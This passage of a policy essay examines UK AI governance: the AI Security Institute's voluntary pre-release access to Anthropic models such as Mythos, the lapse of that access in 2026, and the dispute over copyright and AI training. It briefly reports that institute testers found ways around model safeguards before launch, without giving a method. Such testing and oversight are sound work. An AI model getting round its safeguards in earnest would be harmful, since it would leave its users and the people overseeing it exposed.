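People also moved between government and the AI industry long before Kyle took office, and have continued to do so since he left. Sunak, who founded the institute and has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic, said in an interview that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", according to News Times' *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (2026). The committee that vets former ministers' jobs found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in office in expectation of the Anthropic role, according to its *Advice Letter Rishi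 Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan that Kyle adopted, took a senior post at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a state research funding agency. In September 2026 Onwurah asked the government what assessment of conflicts of interest it had made before agreeing to this arrangement.

### Mythos and the case for voluntary access

The voluntary approach had its greatest success seven months after Kyle left DSIT. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings within six days, according to News Times. Narayan said the institute's researchers considered Mythos the "most capable model we’ve ever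 evaluated for cyber", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. It was the first model to complete AISI's cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks.

In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) took this access as proof of how much the companies trusted AISI. They argued that early access helps both national security and growth, and credited "multiple Conservative and Labour governments" without singling out Kyle. Luke Cavanaugh was then a fellow at GovAI, one of the research organisations that have developed around AISI, so he had some reason to think well of it. Still, a British law could not easily have secured this access, because Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos to the public and could have kept it in America.

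AISI's access to models gave it no control over their release. In the House of Lords, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and of Fable 5, a related model for general use, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister replied that AISI had tested both before launch, which the peer had not disputed. Companies often fix or monitor such weaknesses, so finding one is not always a reason to stop a release, but under the voluntary system the company alone makes that decision.

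The US government then showed how little say Britain had. On 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for everyone, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

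### The release without British testing

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported this first. The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, says that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, that comparable American organisations did get access, and that British officials suspected Anthropic was aligning itself with the Trump administration. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

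The published correspondence of Liam Byrne's business committee does not confirm the story. Byrne (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request, but he did not mention Mythos. The Cabinet Office's response is better support, because it had good reason to deny the report and did not. It told the newspaper only that the institute still worked closely with AI companies, including Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic faced no legal penalty because no British law required it to submit the model.

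By 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) had reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House had asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed an 11 October report in the Telegraph that the administration had reversed this decision.

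Reactions differed over what Britain should learn from the episode. Dacombe (2026) described AISI's earlier access in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* as "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps their government, but thought Britain should respond with soft power instead of bans. Cavanaugh had celebrated AISI's access in July but was more cautious by November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted and should develop other work, such as helping private British firms that check AI systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further, warning that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

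In October Narayan defended the institute by comparing it with the factory inspectorate of 1833, created because earlier laws had achieved little without people to enforce them. The comparison supports his critics as much as him, since Parliament gave the factory inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. By December access seemed to have recovered. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The next day White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to Byrne that the company greatly valued its work with AISI, but refused to give the committee an uncensored copy of an outside report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research.

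### Whether Kyle's promised powers would have helped

Whether the frontier AI bill would have made a difference in September 2026 depends on which version Parliament would have passed. Kyle's version would have put the companies' voluntary commitments into law and made AISI independent of ministers. Independence alone would have made no difference, because without a right of access to a model, AISI would still have had to ask the company for it.

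The commitments might not have helped much either. The ones companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 list testing by a company's home government as one suitable kind of outside evaluation. Anthropic is American, and American testers reportedly had Mythos 5.1, so a law that copied the Seoul wording could have left Anthropic free to bypass AISI.

Computing had reported a stronger version that would have required developers to share frontier models with the institute. That requirement would have covered the case but would have been hard to enforce. Byrne's committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in America and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could have fined a company's local business or restricted its sales. But Mythos 5.1 went only to selected partners, and lawyers could have argued over whether Anthropic had released it in Britain. If the White House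 had turned its request into an order like the one in June, Anthropic would probably have obeyed Washington.

Even so, a legal duty would have forced Anthropic to seek an exemption, keep the model off the British market or openly break the law, and would have given ministers grounds to demand an explanation. Without that duty, the company could stay silent. But no version of Kyle's bill would have made a difference to the weaknesses that AISI reportedly found in Fable 5 before launch, because he never proposed a power to stop a release.

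### Credit and blame

Kyle deserves some credit for keeping the institute going. He took over a body closely associated with a Conservative prime minister, at a time when its American equivalent faced possible abolition. When he left, it had a wider network in government and had kept its work on loss of control. But Sunak's government founded the institute, its staff earned the companies' respect, and its best-known result came under Kendall. Burnham credited Sunak when he praised AISI as "a global asset" in November 2026.

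Kyle's successors also share the blame for September 2026. Kyle left AISI without a right of access after fourteen months in charge, but they had another year to create one and chose not to. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the AI minister said the institute needed no extra statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Things went wrong that September, and by early December ministers had still not given AISI a legal right to see a model.

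Kyle could not have predicted the White House's request, and in 2025 the companies were still cooperating. His successors are harder to defend, because they kept the voluntary system after watching it fail. But Kyle had argued for turning the companies' promises into law, so he cannot claim he overlooked the weakness of a voluntary system.

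## Copyright and the creative industries

For most of 2025 Kyle was in dispute with musicians, authors and film-makers over a plan to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work without asking first. He eventually told MPs he regretted how he had presented the plan. His successor dropped it, but by late 2026 the government had not replaced it.

### What the opt-out would have changed

An AI company has to copy a musician's online recordings to train a model on them. UK law has no broad exception for this, so if she owns the rights, a company doing it in Britain for a commercial product needs her permission, and she can charge for it or refuse. In practice, she may never learn that anyone used her songs, and a company can do the training in another country. AI developers also deny that they infringe British copyright.

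British law already allows some text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. Simkins' *Copyright and AI* explains that the government's proposal would have extended these rules to commercial use of any work a company could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out. A company could therefore have trained AI on a musician's recordings without paying her until she formally reserved her rights. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) noted that the government also planned transparency measures to help owners see and manage how companies used their work.

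Officials later struggled to make the opt-out work. Pinsent Masons' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’* reports evidence that Oliver Ilott, DSIT's interim director general for AI, gave to a Lords committee in January 2026. An opt-out puts a burden on copyright owners, especially small ones. It also does not carry over when someone else reproduces the work. Ilott gave the example of a novel quoted in another person's blog. A musician would face the same problem if a fan used her song in a video.

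He also relayed the more basic objection that if opting out were very easy, everyone would do it and AI companies would gain no material. The scheme could therefore help developers only if many copyright owners failed to opt out. Artists had good reason to distrust it, whatever Kyle intended.

### The preferred option

Kyle presented the Intellectual Property Office's consultation, *Copyright and AI* (2024), to Parliament in December 2024. It set out four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception, or creating an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. The government said it preferred the last.

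The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses. Only 3 per cent backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026), while Broadcast reported that 88 per cent wanted licences in every case. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders, and many repeated or adapted template letters, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Some AI developers and researchers also criticised the opt-out, which they thought was more restrictive than the rules in competing countries.

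Two days after the consultation closed, LBC's *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side* (2025) quoted Kyle as saying he was "really open minded about how we move forward". He had already told artists which option he favoured, so few of them had reason to believe him.

### Kidron's amendments

The dispute moved to Parliament through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered areas such as open banking and digital government. The bill contained no copyright exception, although some press reports said it did. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, used the bill to demand transparency from AI companies. Peers passed her amendment on 12 May 2025 by 272 votes to 125, according to Fortune (2025). More than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, had signed an open letter against the government's plans.

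According to the Irish law firm Matheson, the amendment would have required AI services with a UK link to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about the use of their work. That would have dealt with the musician's practical problem under existing law, which is that she cannot sue a company or sell it a licence if she does not know it has her recordings.

After MPs removed the amendment, peers sent back a revised version, 49D. Kyle argued against it in the Commons on 22 May (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). He agreed that transparency was "essential and immutable" but said it needed its own law, which would also cover licensing and payment. He objected that the amendment contained no enforcement powers and did not specify how ministers should use the powers it gave them, so his successors might use them in "vastly different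 ways". He also warned that much of the copying had already happened abroad, where British law did not apply.

Kyle was right about enforcement, but his other objections were weaker. A broader British law would have faced the same difficulty with foreign companies, as he partly conceded when he said that it would have to attract them to Britain. The amendment would not have left everything to ministers, either. The House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) called for draft regulations within six months of a government report on copyright and AI, and both Houses would have had to approve them. The government published that report in March 2026, so the draft would have been due by that September. A reluctant minister might have avoided this, because supporters stressed that the amendment said "may" instead of "must".

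Polly Billington, a Labour MP, suggested as a compromise that the government take reserve powers to use if AI companies broke the rules, but Kyle refused. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the culture committee, told him that a later law would not come in time to protect creative workers' livelihoods.

### Kyle's expression of regret

In the same speech Kyle said he regretted that the consultation and the bill had collided. He also regretted that, because he had named a preferred option, "it appeared to some that I had taken a side" before everyone felt heard. When a Labour MP asked whether he had abandoned the opt-out, he said he had once believed it could bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case".

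This was a real concession on the opt-out. Otherwise, Kyle regretted the timing and the impression he had given, but still aimed to change the law. He insisted that existing copyright law was "very certain" but "not fit for purpose". John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, pointed out that the foreword to Kyle's consultation had suggested the law was uncertain.

Kyle's apology did not satisfy the Lords. Peers then asked for a draft transparency bill within three months, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, and MPs rejected that as well. On 4 June a minister warned peers that they might bring down the whole bill, including its help for bereaved parents and its new offences on intimate deepfakes. Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025) records her calling such a step "unprecedented".

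The Lords gave way on 11 June. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that the government shortened a deadline from twelve months to nine in the final exchange. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), the Act required the government to produce an economic impact assessment and a report within that time. Kidron and her allies had won this timetable but no new rights for musicians, and Kyle remained free to decide the policy later.

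### Verdicts on Kyle and his department

Within weeks of Kyle's move, the Music Publishers Association was hoping for a change of policy, and its *Policy Download* (2025) said the reshuffle signalled a "possible reset". The most direct criticism of Kyle appeared on 24 November in *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI* (2025), an article in the music trade publication Complete Music Update. It said that while Kyle was Science Secretary, many in the creative industries had criticised him for being "too close to big tech" while tech companies lobbied for looser copyright rules. The article named none of these critics.

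Kidron, quoted in the same article, blamed the government as a whole, saying it had "lost the trust of the entire creative community" by failing to deal with copyright earlier in the year.

Lisa Nandy's admissions carry more weight, because she had been culture secretary throughout the dispute and was criticising a policy she shared. In January 2026 she told peers that stating a preference had been a "mistake", and that the government had not anticipated or fully understood the problems with an opt-out. On 1 June she told an audience at SXSW London that "we got it wrong in the first instance", according to Screen Daily. She did not single out Kyle on either occasion, but he had presented the consultation, so her criticism applies to him at least as much as to her.

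### How far Kendall departed from Kyle

Kendall announced in November 2025 that she and Nandy were "resetting the discussion". Kyle had already used the word while at DSIT, saying in a UK government press release that new expert groups would help the two sides to "reset". The groups' members included Sony Music, the Publishers Association, OpenAI and Meta. Computer Weekly noted that sources close to Kyle had indicated as early as May 2025 that the opt-out was no longer his preferred option.

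Kendall mostly continued this process for some months. In her December progress statement to Parliament, Kendall (2025) described round tables, meetings with MPs and peers, and four technical working groups, but proposed no policy. On 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed, Kendall (2026) told Parliament that the government "no longer have a preferred option". The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirmed that the government no longer favoured the opt-out, citing the hostile responses, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in the market.

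Kendall therefore made official a retreat that Kyle had begun, and on transparency she offered artists less than he had. Kyle had promised legislation "as soon as I can", though he left the post before he had to deliver it. In January 2026 Nandy was still saying that the government would legislate. The March report proposed only to develop best practice with industry, which would inform "any future potential legislation".

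Dan Conway, head of the Publishers Association, welcomed the March announcement but told Publishers Weekly that "not all potentially damaging avenues have been closed down". He feared the government might still create an exception for science and research.

### The AI industry's case

AI developers told the consultation that an exception would support innovation in Britain. Their argument depends on competition between countries. The government's report lists the United States, the European Union and Japan as places where developers can train on publicly available work without a licence under certain conditions, or argue that they can. This gives companies some reason to build their models there. Kyle accepted the developers' argument and told MPs that the existing position was a barrier to investment. Technology companies also supported transparency in principle, but wanted the commitments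 to be general and led by industry.

The government's own report found it uncertain whether copyright reform would bring significant AI investment to Britain. If companies can train a model in America and sell it in Britain, a British copyright exception might attract little new business. For the same reason, keeping the existing law gives artists only limited protection. In *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026), Barbara Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee on communications, complained that AI-generated material was already replacing human work and "undercutting paid commissions". She blamed technology companies based mostly across the Atlantic. The companies had done this without any British opt-out.

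The retreat of March 2026 therefore did the AI industry less harm than the bitterness of the dispute might suggest. Developers lost the prospect of an exception that some had considered too narrow, and they could still train models abroad. Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) argued that the government was now less interested in having models trained in Britain than in getting British organisations to adopt AI systems, including those built on models trained elsewhere. Ministers also offered the industry other help, such as £500 million for a unit to build new British AI businesses.

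### What remained unresolved

In September 2026 Dinenage said that Britain was "no further forward than we were two years ago", a period that includes time under both Kyle and Kendall. She was speaking in *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview published by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects payments for writers and would gain from a larger licensing market.

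The letter of 13 October from Dinenage's committee, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), gives details that support the complaint. Dinenage first asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. Kendall had promised a summer consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or likeness), and Dinenage had to ask when it would start. She also asked about a promised task force on labelling AI-generated content and a review of the tools that let creators control their work online.

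The break-up of DSIT had caused this confusion. Dinenage sent her letter to the culture department, but the business department had written the government's latest statement on the subject in August. Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, had called for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use, and had more than 10,000 signatures. The business department replied that it was still considering whether government had a role. Fifteen months earlier, Kyle had told MPs that transparency was the foundation of any solution.

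### Copyright and the delay to AI safety legislation

Kyle's promise of 22 May 2025 connected the copyright dispute with AI safety. He asked MPs to reject Kidron's amendment in return for a comprehensive law. Within weeks ministers were also calling the AI bill "comprehensive", and it would now cover copyright as well as frontier models. When a Labour MP asked what would happen if voluntary transparency failed, Kyle replied that, without an answer, his future legislation might not "get through either House".

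The government then delayed both the copyright rules and the AI bill. Engadget's *UK government delays AI copyright rules amid artist outcry* quoted a Financial Times source who said copyright would be "kicked down the road", and reported that an AI bill was no longer expected in the next King's Speech.

The frontier AI bill was already late when Kyle opened the copyright consultation in December 2024, and press reports attributed the bill's next delay to fear of Trump, not to copyright. Copyright does not explain the bill's abandonment either. The government could have returned to a short bill on frontier models when Kendall set copyright reform aside in March 2026, but she had already all but ruled one out.

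The copyright dispute probably delayed the safety bill somewhat in the second half of 2025, because a bill that covered copyright had to settle questions nobody had answers to. The dispute also gave ministers a respectable reason to wait. But they had chosen to combine the two subjects and could have separated them at any point.
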